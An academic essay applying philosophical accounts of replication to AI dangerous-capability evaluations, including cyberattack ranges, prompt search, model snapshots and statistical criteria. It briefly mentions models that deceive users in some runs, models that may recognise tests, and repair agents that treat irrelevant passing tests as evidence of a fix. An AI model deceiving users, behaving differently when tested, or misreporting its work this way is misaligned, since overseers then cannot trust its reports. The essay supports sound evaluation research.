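Feest (2019), in *Why Replication Is Overrated*, thinks that errors of this last sort are the ones psychologists should worry about. Her example is the "Mozart effect", the supposed improvement in reasoning after listening to Mozart. Suppose an experimenter plays children a fast Mozart piece in a major key and their scores on an intelligence test go up. The cause might be Mozart, the speed or the key. If it is the key, the effect is real but the experimenter is wrong to attribute it to Mozart.

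Feest calls this the problem of *conceptual scope*. Playing the same piece to more children can help rule out *random error*, such as an unusual group of children, but not *systematic error*, which occurs when an experimenter credits an effect to the wrong feature of the experiment. She writes that a direct replication may provide evidence for the existence of something, but "it cannot say existence of what".

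Repeating a study can repeat its flaws. Crandall and Sherman describe a 1956 experiment on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. Psychologists repeated it successfully for decades, in many laboratories and with different kinds of people, but all of those direct replications had the same design flaw. Heit and Rotello (2018) similarly warn that researchers who repeat a study without checking its statistical assumptions can become more confident in a wrong conclusion.

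Feest argues that trying to solve the problem with a different piece of Mozart or a different test of reasoning begs the question. To treat the second experiment as another test of the same effect, the experimenters must already know which features matter, which is what they are trying to find out. If the results differ, they cannot tell why from the data alone. Feest would call such work exploration, and she thinks it is more central to psychology than replication is.

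Hudson offers three answers. One is that experimenters can say in advance that the second experiment should give the same result. They assume something about which features matter, but the experiment could prove them wrong, so they haven't assumed their conclusion. Another is that a repeat that fails by more than chance would explain reveals a systematic error in somebody's understanding. These two answers work well for failed repeats but less well for successful ones, because a second Mozart piece that was also fast and in a major key would produce the same result without exposing the mistake.

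His third answer is that a search for systematic errors itself depends on stable results. To check that the observers in the caffeine study really were misled, one might watch a video of what they said, and the video must be the same every time. But watching a recording again yields no new data, so it is a reproduction in the National Academies' sense, and the example does not show that the search depends on replication. Hudson's broader point, that it would be hard to find the cause of an effect that comes and goes unpredictably, is sounder.

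This objection is weaker against Machery than it may seem, because he agrees that replications test reliability and leave much of validity to other studies. He can also reply that the seriousness of the problem depends on what the experimenter resamples. If the claim is about Mozart's music in general, the piece is a random factor. Suppose half the pieces in the population are in a minor key. Ten pieces drawn at random would all be in a major key only about once in 1,000 times, so an effect of the key would probably show up in the results. Resampling only the children would never reveal it. But new pieces would not help if the intelligence test measured the children's mood, because the test would still be a fixed factor.

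### One evaluation repeat under each account

Suppose a team runs a model snapshot on 40 network-attack tasks and the model solves 24. A second team uses the same snapshot, tasks, prompts, token budget and grader, but its own scaffold, and the model solves 8. The gap is too large to be explained by random variation between runs.

| Account | What to call the repeat | What the score of 8 means |
|---|---|---|
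| Machery, if the first team made a claim only about its own scaffold | Extension | The score of 24 stands for the first scaffold |
| Machery, if the claim was about competent scaffolds in general | Failed replication | There is reason to doubt the claim |
| Schmidt | Replication, to look for an artefact or to generalise | The first scaffold had a flaw, or the finding has a limit |
| Nosek and Errington | Replication, if a low score would lower confidence in the claim; otherwise a test of generalisability | The claim is weaker, if the repeat was a replication |
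| Devezer and Buzbas | Non-exact replication, unless the scaffolds are equivalent for the inference | Nobody can say much until they know which features of a scaffold matter |
| Hudson | Experimental replication | The first score may have depended on its scaffold |
| Feest | Exploration | It is unclear what the first score measured |

Some of these verdicts differ only in wording. If the first team's claim was about its own scaffold, Machery calls the repeat an "extension" and Hudson calls it an "experimental replication". Both can agree that the scaffold changed but the model and tasks did not, and that the score of 8 does not show that the 24 was a fluke. Schmidt's term for the same situation is "replication to generalise".

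The choice between Machery's account and Nosek and Errington's definition can change how evaluators treat the first result. Suppose the first team limited its claim to its own scaffold, but other evaluators expected any competent scaffold to do about as well. On Nosek and Errington's definition, the repeat is then a replication, and its low score is a reason to re-examine the first team's score of 24. Perhaps the first scaffold leaked some of the answers. On Machery's account, the first score stands, and the second team has learned something about a different set-up. A developer that had to act if the model could solve 20 tasks might investigate the first result under Nosek and Errington's definition but act on it at once under Machery's account.

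Devezer and Buzbas would also disagree with Machery if the claim was about competent scaffolds in general. He would already count the low score against the claim, but they would first want someone to vary the tools, the memory and the other features of the scaffold separately. Feest's question would remain even if both teams reran their tests and got 24 and 8 every time, because the scores would not show how much of the difference came from a scaffold helping the model and how much from a scaffold hindering it.

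## What does the evaluation claim, and which parts does that claim treat as sampled?

In the example of the 40 network-attack tasks, Machery's verdict depended on whether the first team's claim was about its own scaffold or about competent scaffolds in general. The same question arises for the prompts, the tasks and every other part of an evaluation. To apply his account, a second team has to know which component each part belongs to and exactly what the first team claimed.

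### Sorting the parts into components

Machery's four components suit experiments on people, where the units are usually obvious. In an AI evaluation, most parts could belong to more than one component.

| Part | Possible component | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | Unit or treatment | It is a unit if the evaluators test one model, and a treatment if they compare several on the same tasks |
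| Scaffold | Part of the unit, treatment or setting | It is part of the unit if the score is for the combined system, a treatment if the study compares scaffolds, and a setting if it is only a means of running the model |
| Sampling settings | Part of the unit, treatment or setting | The same considerations apply as for the scaffold |
| Run | Unit or setting | It is a unit if the claim is about attempts, and part of the setting if it is just another occasion for testing the same model |
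| Task | Treatment or measurement | It is a treatment if the claim is about how the model handles that problem, and a measurement if it is one item in a test of a broader skill |
| Prompt | Treatment or setting | It is a treatment if the study compares prompts, and otherwise a setting |
| Environment | Treatment or setting | It is a treatment if the study compares, say, defended and undefended networks |
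| Grader | Measurement | It also belongs to the setting if the model sees its verdicts during a run |
| Summary statistic | Measurement | There is no real alternative |

The hardest choice is the unit, because it is unclear where a model ends. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, point out that a language model is at its core a function that takes a list of tokens and scores each possible next token. Producing text also requires a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and a procedure for choosing among the scored tokens. Commercial products add hidden instructions, content filters and tools. Harding and Sharadin count only the core function as the model and treat everything else as *background conditions*, like the lighting when someone judges a vase.

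They admit that this choice is largely a convention, and suggest treating a feature as part of the model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed across all evaluations of that model. They add that very complex scaffolding may amount to a new model. One drawback of this rule is that the unit can change when evaluators change their practices. If everyone tests a model through the same interface, the interface is part of the unit, but it stops being part of it once a few teams bypass it. Machery's account is more stable because he would look at what the original evaluators claimed, whatever other teams did later.

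The sample size also depends on the choice of unit. *AgenticVBench* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents edit video. It ran seven models in 20 combinations of model and harness, three times on each of 100 tasks, for a total of 6,000 runs. It scored the combinations because changing the harness alone could move a model's score by up to 20 percentage points. A conclusion about current models in general would rest on only seven examples, however many runs there were. Similarly, AISI's ten runs of The Last Ones sample the runs that Mythos Preview might produce, but they involve only one model, just as ten memory tests of H.M. would involve only one patient.

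A score for a bare model may also be a poor guide to an agent built from it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. The bare model reads a short description and picks an answer, while an agent has to work out the situation from emails, files and messages, and can then act on it. Applying the model's result to the agent requires an assumption they call *scaffold-generalization*. They separate this from *situation-generalization*, the assumption that behaviour carries over from one real situation to another. They discuss how models tend to behave, not what models can do, and say that whether scaffold-generalization holds is still an open empirical question. But a capability evaluation also needs both assumptions if its conclusion is meant to apply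 beyond the scaffold and environment it used.

### One word for different repeats

Researchers have not settled which parts of an evaluation a claim treats as sampled, so they can use "replication" for changes that their colleagues would treat as comparisons between different systems. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, studied agents that fix software bugs. Such an agent often treats a passing test as evidence that it has fixed the bug, even though the test would also have passed on the faulty code. Xu and Wu told some agents when this had happened and gave others only a general reminder to check their evidence. Compared with the reminder, the specific feedback cut the share of runs that ended with no relevant evidence by 7.8 percentage points.

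Xu and Wu then ran what they call "two exploratory replications", one with a different scaffold and one with a different model. The specific feedback had no detectable advantage over the reminder in either. If the original claim was about GPT-5.6 Sol in its first scaffold, Machery would call both repeats extensions, and the first result would stand. If the claim was about repair agents in general, both could be failed replications. The failure with the new scaffold would be weak evidence, because the problem was already rare there, affecting 8.3% of runs without feedback compared with 23.8% in the original scaffold. Xu and Wu conclude that the feedback adds measurable value only with the original model and scaffold, which fits reading the repeats as extensions.

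Cao and colleagues also varied the model and the scaffold, but they treated each combination as a separate competitor. The second and third runs of each combination on each task are the closest their study comes to a replication in Machery's terms.

### What it means for a model to be able to do something

Evaluators mostly want to know what a model *can* do. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines a capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. This definition makes capabilities easy to measure, but it is awkward for dangerous capabilities because a criminal who gets hold of the model will not follow the protocol.

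Harding and Sharadin propose a more demanding definition, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) has since adopted. Their example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he judges one vase correctly, he may have been lucky, so he has to be right reliably over a range of vases. If he makes mistakes in a dark room, he may still have the ability. Psychologists distinguish this underlying ability, *competence*, from *performance*, what somebody does on a particular occasion. If Kevin judges every vase correctly because he has memorised the labels, his perfect score is no evidence that he can detect forgeries.

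The distinction between competence and performance matters for models because small details can make them fail tests of abilities they have. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares them to a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs only because she does not understand the question's wording. Similarly, a model can fail because it cannot answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it has the ability.

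Harding and Sharadin define a model as able to do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which, across many instances of the task, it reliably succeeds when it is "trying" to do X. A model is "trying" to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X, which does not imply that the model has intentions.

Harding and Sharadin suggest a way to test what a model is doing. A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" may be adding. If it is, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the sign. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question would fail the test because it would still answer 57 after the first change. For a network attack, evaluators could move the weakness to another server, which should change what the model does, and rename the company, which should make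 no difference. They would have to compare success rates and general methods instead of exact outputs, since long runs differ by chance. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone will not always show what a model is doing, and that researchers may have to examine its internal workings.

The definition also affects how evaluators count refusals. Suppose a model refuses eight of ten requests to attack a network and succeeds in the other two. A user who does nothing to prevent refusals would see a 20% success rate. Under Harding and Sharadin's procedure, evaluators discard the refusals, because the model was not trying, and are left with two successes in two attempts. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions from so few attempts, but they think much safety training makes a model less likely to try without making it less able. A second team that counted refusals as failures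 could report a much lower score from identical behaviour.

They make a similar point about content filters. If a filter blocked every harmful output, the product would lack the ability, but the model inside it would still have it. The filter is therefore a fixed factor if the claim is about the product, but evaluators can remove it if the claim is about the model.

### "It can do the task"

After testing a model on network attacks, an evaluator might claim that the model can carry them out, that it succeeds at a certain rate, or that it cannot carry them out. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly distinguishes capabilities that are robustly present in a model, partially present, or completely absent. The evaluator's three possible claims need different evidence, and they differ in which factors they treat as fixed and which as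 random.

When the claim is that a model snapshot can complete one particular attack, the snapshot, the attack and the definition of success are fixed. The runs are treated as sampled, because the claim isn't about those particular runs. If the claim is about a type of attack, the attacks tested are treated as sampled too.

The prompt and the scaffold fit Machery's scheme less easily. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, the model only has to succeed under *some* set of conditions, so success with one prompt is enough, and that prompt does not have to represent others. A second team checking the result should keep that prompt, which in practice makes it a fixed factor. If the team writes a worse prompt and the model fails, the failure is hardly any evidence against the claim.

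Two results agree here if they fall on the same side of a threshold, such as the two independent successes that McFadyen and colleagues require. Harding and Sharadin note that the threshold should depend on the capability, because for some harmful capabilities a single success in any situation may be cause for concern.

The number of runs has to be part of the claim as well. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) separates a model's *accuracy*, its chance of success in a single attempt, from its *capability*, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

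1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 99% chance in 100. A team with 10 runs and a team with 100 could easily end up on opposite sides of the threshold even if their tests were otherwise the same.

### "It succeeds 30% of the time"

A claim about a rate needs more of the evaluation to stay fixed. The model's success rate may differ with every prompt, scaffold and token budget, so the evaluators must either keep these the same or specify a population of them and report the average rate over it. The claim treats the runs as sampled, and also the tasks if the rate is meant to hold for attacks of that kind. *Foundational Challenges* describes one way to make this explicit, which is to state the domain of every capability claim, the set of inputs over which the model shows the capability.

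Even when the domain is stated, different patterns of success can produce the same rate. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary model that makes four attempts at each of ten tasks. At first it solves nine tasks on every attempt and never solves the tenth. Its overall success rate could later fall to 60% because it has lost capability, solving six tasks on every attempt and the other four on none, or because it has lost reliability, solving nine tasks on some but not all attempts. A second team that also gets 60% has therefore confirmed the average, but may have seen a different pattern of successes.

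Two measured rates will almost never be identical, so the teams need a rule for how close they must be. One option is a *prediction interval*, which Spence and Stanley (2016) describe in *Prediction Interval* as the range of results to expect in a replication from sampling error alone. The interval depends on the first result and the sizes of both samples. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* lists it as a way to check whether the second estimate is statistically consistent with the first.

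Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 runs of The Last Ones, which gives a 95% prediction interval of 0 to about 7 completions for another ten runs. The interval is this wide because both samples are small. Ten failures would be surprising if the true chance of success were known to be 30%, but three successes in ten are also compatible with a much lower chance. After 30 completions in 100 runs, the interval for another 100 would be roughly 17 to 43.

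If a second team does ten runs and the model fails all ten, the result is consistent with AISI's under the prediction interval. But the results would conflict if the teams had agreed to count rates as similar only when they were within 20 percentage points of each other, or if the test was whether the model succeeded at least twice. Before the second test, the teams should therefore choose a criterion that fits the claim.

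The prediction interval is also a lenient criterion when the first study was small. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* used it to compare repeats of laboratory cancer experiments with the originals, and counted 56 of 97 positive effects (58%) as replicated. It warns that the more uncertain an original finding is, the harder it is for a replication to disconfirm it. Evaluators who do only a few runs in effect make a claim that is very hard to contradict.

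### "It cannot do the task"

Developers often want to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, this means that no set of background conditions exists in which the model reliably succeeds when it tries. Evaluators can test only a few sets, so they can usually claim at most that the model cannot do the task under reasonable elicitation.

The snapshot, the task (or type of task) and the definition of success are again fixed, but the prompts, scaffolds, tools and budgets now represent the population of all reasonable ones. The claim is about every member of this population, not their average. If 99 reasonable scaffolds fail and one works, the claim is false even though the average success rate is close to zero.

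A second result agrees with the first if the model again stays below the threshold. How much this establishes depends partly on the number of runs. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a task as practically impossible for a model if the model fails all of a large number of attempts, such as 128. After 128 failures in 128 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 3/128, or 2.3%. Even at that rate, someone who could make 100 independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of at least one success. After ten failures in ten runs, the upper bound would be about 26%. These bounds apply only to the prompt and scaffold that the evaluators used.

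*Foundational Challenges* also describes a looser definition of capability, under which a model has a capability if some circuit inside it can carry out the computation, even if that circuit is never active. No number of failed runs could show that a model lacks a capability in this sense, so evaluators have good reason to keep the words "under reasonable elicitation" in their claims.

### Why the best prompt is not a sample

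Evaluators try many prompts and scaffolds and keep whichever scores best, so the result is a maximum over the ones they tried. Because they don't pick prompts to represent other prompts, resampling them is hard to justify, even though there are endless ways to write a prompt and few people care about any particular wording.

They have a good reason for this, since results from a typical prompt reveal little about what a determined attacker could achieve. Harding and Sharadin recommend the same for comparisons between models. They argue that using the same prompt for every model would be unfair, because it may suit one better than another, and that evaluators should find the conditions in which each model does best. Their requirement that the model be trying to do the task rules out some bad prompts, such as one that contains the answer, but not a prompt that scored highest by chance.

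Suppose a team writes 20 prompts and tries each on 50 tasks. Unknown to the team, the prompts are all equally good. Each gives the model a 30% chance on every task, independently of the others. A single prompt should then solve 15 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of

√(50 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 3.2 tasks,

or about 6.5 percentage points. Any one prompt has less than a 5% chance of scoring 42% or more. But the best of the 20 has a better than 60% chance of doing so, and its expected score is about 42%. With 100 prompts, the best would be expected to score about 47%. The model is no better in the second case, and the team has only searched longer.

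If the team tries its winning prompt on 50 fresh tasks, it should expect the score to fall back to 30%. New runs on the old tasks would produce the same fall in this example, because the prompts differ only by luck in the runs. If the winner had scored well because it suited the original 50 tasks, the team would need fresh tasks to find that out. Real prompts differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead is usually genuine and the score falls less. It also falls less when many tasks are so easy or so hard that every prompt gets the same result.

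### Must a replication repeat the search?

A second team could repeat this study in two ways. If it tests the winning prompt on new tasks, it will probably get about 30% and conclude that the original result failed to replicate. If it writes 20 prompts of its own, tries them on new tasks and reports the best score, it will probably get about 42% and conclude that the result replicated. The second repeat is more faithful to the original, since it follows the same procedure with new prompts, tasks and runs. But the agreement doesn't show that the winning prompt succeeds 42% of the time, because both teams reported the same score they used to choose the prompt. That conclusion would be invalid even though the procedure is reliable in Machery's sense.

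The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of tasks and report its score on another. The first team would then have reported about 30%, and both kinds of repeat would tend to produce a similar score if the second team also tested its chosen prompt on fresh tasks.

Whether the second team has to search for a prompt again depends on the claim. The second team needs only the prompt that worked if the first team claimed that the model can do the task, or claimed a success rate with that prompt. In the latter case, the prompt is a fixed factor, so using a new one would make the study an extension.

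But the first team might have claimed something broader, such as that a skilled group with two weeks can get this model to solve 30% of such tasks. The claim then covers other groups and the prompts they would find, so testing this part in a replication requires another group to do its own search. On this view, the sampled items are whole searches instead of single prompts, so a team that searched once has a sample of one, even if it tried hundreds of prompts.

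If an evaluation claims that the model cannot do the task, a second search of the same strength can show whether the first team missed something. Finding nothing again adds some support for the claim, though two teams that use the same methods may well overlook the same prompt. A stronger search is a better test of whether the claim is true.

### When a later success refutes the claim

Suppose that in March a team tries 20 prompts in one scaffold, sees no success in 500 runs, and concludes that the model cannot carry out a certain attack. In September another team gives the same model snapshot a better scaffold, and the model succeeds in eight of ten runs. If the new scaffold counts as reasonable, the March conclusion was false.

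The team that ran the March experiment was wrong to infer from its own failure that nobody could succeed. That mistake is a problem of validity and doesn't show that the experiment was unreliable. If anyone repeated it with the same scaffold, the model would probably fail 500 times again.

The September test should not count against the reliability of the March test, even if the September scaffold belongs to the population in the March claim and the September test is therefore a failed replication. Reliability is about what would usually happen if someone drew another scaffold from that population, and the September team looked for a scaffold that would work instead of drawing one at random. Perhaps 99 in 100 reasonable scaffolds would have failed, in which case the March outcome was highly reliable and the claim was still false. Machery's definition of reliability suits claims about what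 usually happens better than claims that something never happens, which a single deliberately chosen test can refute.

The March team could still argue that the September scaffold went beyond reasonable elicitation. It could make a similar argument if the September team had fine-tuned the model, that is, trained its weights a little further. Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned model as a different model, but they think that if very little training brings out an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it.

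What counts as reasonable depends on which danger the evaluators are worried about. If they are worried about misuse, they need to find whatever malicious people could find. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify assuming they have done so, especially if they can fine-tune the model and test a version without safety training, while the public has only monitored access. If evaluators are worried that the model might cause harm on its own, Barnett and Thiergart argue that they must get close to the true limit of what it can do, and do not see how anyone could currently justify a claim to have reached it. By that standard, the March claim already covered the September scaffold.

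## Is testing another model snapshot a replication?

In May 2026, a month after its first report on Claude Mythos Preview, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and the older one in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed it in 3 of 10.

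The attack range had the same design each time, so one could describe either result as a repeat of the April test with a different model. Whether either was a replication depends on how widely AISI meant its April result to apply.

### If the claim is about one snapshot

The narrowest claim AISI could make is that the April snapshot completes The Last Ones in about 30% of runs. For that claim, the snapshot is fixed, as the patient H.M. was in memory studies, and only the runs are sampled, so a second team replicates the test by running the same weights again. Testing the newer checkpoint or GPT-5.5 is an extension. GPT-5.5's identical score doesn't help confirm the April snapshot's score, because nobody had claimed that the two models were equally good.

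Evaluators need several runs because the result of one is a poor guide to the next. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US standards agency, summarises a study that ran each task five times on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Agents often succeeded on one run and failed on another under the same conditions. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but an overall measure that included consistency improved only slightly. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a more capable snapshot needs fewer runs. The researchers call their findings preliminary and used a limited set of benchmarks, so results on network attacks may vary more or less than theirs.

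Evaluators also have to decide which runs to include in the sample. In December 2026 AISI reported results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. Leaving that run out is reasonable because the model didn't cause the problem. If the model had crashed its own machine, leaving the run out would have inflated the score.

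### Do the two Mythos checkpoints differ?

The two checkpoints together completed 9 of 20 runs of The Last Ones. Randomly splitting those 20 results into two groups of ten would produce a difference of three or more completions about 37% of the time. This is the p-value from Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small sets of successes and failures. The counts alone are therefore not enough to conclude that the checkpoints differ. Six completions is also within the prediction interval of 0 to about 7 for ten more runs of the April weights.

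Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, provides some further evidence. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that no model had done so before, including the earlier Mythos. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, an exact test that combines both ranges gives a p-value of about 0.07. The newer checkpoint is probably better, but the evidence is not conclusive. AISI says later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what frontier models can do. Its estimates did change, though part of the change could be chance.

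Ten runs of each snapshot are too few to detect anything but a very large difference. When one snapshot completes 3 of 10 runs, the other would have to complete at least 9 of 10 for Fisher's test to give a p-value below 0.05. A team would need between 40 and 50 runs of each snapshot to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. Help Net Security gives the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy as $168, so 50 such runs would cost about $8,400. The median run lasted 15.4 hours.

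A few runs are enough to detect a large difference. GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in all 12 runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Even if AISI had given Sol only three attempts, the p-value would have been about 0.002.

| Range | Model | Completed runs | Exact 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, older checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
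| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* interprets the December results as showing that the Astra models are far better than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may well be true, but the comparison is indirect. Both the model and the range changed between April and December, and the new range, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted route to the target. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is much more direct because AISI tested that model on the same range.

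### If the claim is about a product, a recipe or a trend

Few people care about one particular set of weights. Companies buy access to a product, and governments want to know what a product can do. Suppose, then, that the April claim covered every version of Claude Mythos Preview. The newer checkpoint is one of those versions, so testing it looks like a replication.

A developer usually makes a new checkpoint by training the previous one further to improve it, so successive checkpoints are not interchangeable members of a group. Testing both is more like testing one child before and after a year of school than like testing two children. If the scores differ, the extra training may be the cause, and a fixed factor is supposed to rule out that explanation.

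A claim about a *training recipe* is easier to fit into Machery's scheme. A recipe is the code, data and procedure used to train a model. The resulting model also depends on a random seed, which sets things like the starting weights and the order of the data. If someone claims that a recipe produces models that can attack networks, the trained models are the sample, and a replication would train another model from a new seed. Researchers can do this with small models. Almost nobody could afford to repeat a frontier model's training just to check an evaluation, so a claim about a frontier training recipe rests on a single trained model.

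In claims about trends, each model is one observation among several. AISI estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of cyber task it completes 80% of the time, with length measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 it estimated that time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. To check that no single model was responsible for this result, AISI left out each one in turn, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend.

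On Machery's account, the results from the two new models extend AISI's study to a later period and do not count against its February estimate, so they are not a failed replication of the trend. AISI states that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, which limits the claim to the models it had already tested. The new results would have counted against the curve if AISI had published it as a forecast.

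Nosek and Errington's definition gives the best argument for treating a test of a new checkpoint as a replication even when the claim is about the old one. If the newer Mythos checkpoint had failed all ten runs of The Last Ones, AISI would have had reason to check whether the three successes in April were genuine, because people expect an update to preserve most of a model's abilities.

Machery can answer that the failure would count against the April result only if we assume that the update did not make the model worse at attacking networks. Developers sometimes want an update to reduce this ability. If Anthropic had trained the newer checkpoint to refuse requests to attack networks, that checkpoint could fail every run even though the April result was correct. Rerunning the evaluation on the April weights would test the April result without any assumption about updates, but it requires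 access to those weights.

### Same name, different model

A second team may not know that it has a different snapshot. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who study how AI affects people's performance. Several problems described in the paper came from unannounced updates. One researcher said the model started refusing many more requests while the team was designing an experiment, and the team could no longer get the earlier snapshot. Developers can also change the hidden instructions, safety filters or tools around a model without changing its weights. A team could therefore run the original script with the same model name and unknowingly carry out an extension instead of a replication.

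Paskov and colleagues report proposals for developers to label each model version and guarantee that it won't change during a study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends "pinning" the model version, which means using one version throughout, and watching for drift. An outside team can check for drift itself by running the same few tasks at the start and end of a study, though it would probably miss small changes.

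Pinning stops working when the developer withdraws the model. After that, researchers without the weights can't replicate a result about that snapshot. They can at most reproduce the scores from saved records. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can download them. AISI has also run The Last Ones on some of these models, and a second team could repeat those tests as long as somebody keeps the weights and the range. For closed models, Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers could give researchers access to old snapshots through secure environments without releasing them publicly.

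The version that evaluators test may also differ from the one the public gets. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy with its safeguards disabled. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI used a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November, and that OpenAI released the model in the middle of that month. An outside team repeating the test on the public product could see far fewer successes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

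Such a team would have learned something about the product's safeguards but almost nothing about whether AISI's score was reliable. If the safeguards are filters outside the model, both versions may have the same weights and differ only in the software around them. If training produced the refusals, the version without them has different weights and is another snapshot. OpenAI credits new training techniques for part of Astra's higher refusal rate, so the public model may differ from the test version in both ways.

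Evaluators who remove safeguards should therefore say which version their claim is about. "GPT-6.2 Astra can compromise a hardened network" could refer to the model without safeguards or to the product, and the December tests support the claim only for the former.

### What does rerunning an old test on a new model establish?

Many published evaluations test models that others have already surpassed. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education, and scored the models on an index that combines many benchmarks. The median paper tested a model about 10 points below the best one publicly available at the time, roughly 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Some of this gap arises because researchers test a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family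 is already available.

The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with full text gave the date of their tests, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the rest. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.5 points. Two other studies measured the models' age instead of their ability. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the average time between a model's release and a paper about it grew from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in mid-2026. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined 40 hand-picked publications and found that the newest model was typically about nine months old and that few publications identified the exact system tested.

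Failing to identify the model precisely is a more serious obstacle to replication than the model's age. A second team can repeat a test of an old model if it knows which snapshot to use and can still get it. Reasoning models can work through a problem at length before answering. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full-text papers on these models reported whether the reasoning was switched on, so a team replicating one of the others would have to guess the setting.

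They also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general. On Machery's account, a claim like this makes the model a random factor, so a study of one model has a sample size of one. A new model would be another draw from the same population if "AI" included models that did not exist when the paper appeared. If it meant only the AI of that year, a later model comes from a different population. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* recommends separating historical measurement from conclusions about the present, because a study's results can remain correct for an old model but provide little evidence about current ones.

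Some researchers have proposed rerunning important AI safety experiments on every major new model, and Gringras and Salahshoor describe rerunning evaluations on current frontier models as "a form of replication". These reruns are useful because people deciding what to do about a new model need results from that model, but for most original claims they are extensions rather than replications.

The main weakness of using another snapshot to test the original result is that a disagreement between the two results is hard to interpret. Suppose a 2024 paper reports that a model deceives its users in 40% of runs, and a 2026 model does so in 5%. The new model may behave better, or the first result may have come from a bug or an unusual set of runs. The developer may also have trained the new model on the published paper, in which case the same prompts no longer test the same thing.

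Running the old snapshot again alongside the new one would help separate these possibilities. If the old snapshot still deceives users in about 40% of runs, the original result has replicated and the two models respond differently to the test. If it now does so in 5% of runs, the original result is in doubt, or something else in the set-up has changed. This would roughly double the cost, but it would combine a replication with an extension. The team would still need new materials to tell whether the new model behaves better or merely recognises the test.

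### When people are the units

Some dangerous-capability evaluations are *human uplift trials*, which measure how much access to an AI system improves people's performance at a task. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the system, then compare the groups. The participants are the units and the model is the treatment, so Machery's scheme fits these trials much as it fits the depression study.

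Hong and colleagues published a trial of this kind in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do biology laboratory work with or without help from language models available in mid-2025. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. So few people finished in either group that the effect of the models remains uncertain. If the groups were about equal in size, a 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to about 7 points higher, so the trial can't rule out that access to the models doubled the completion rate.

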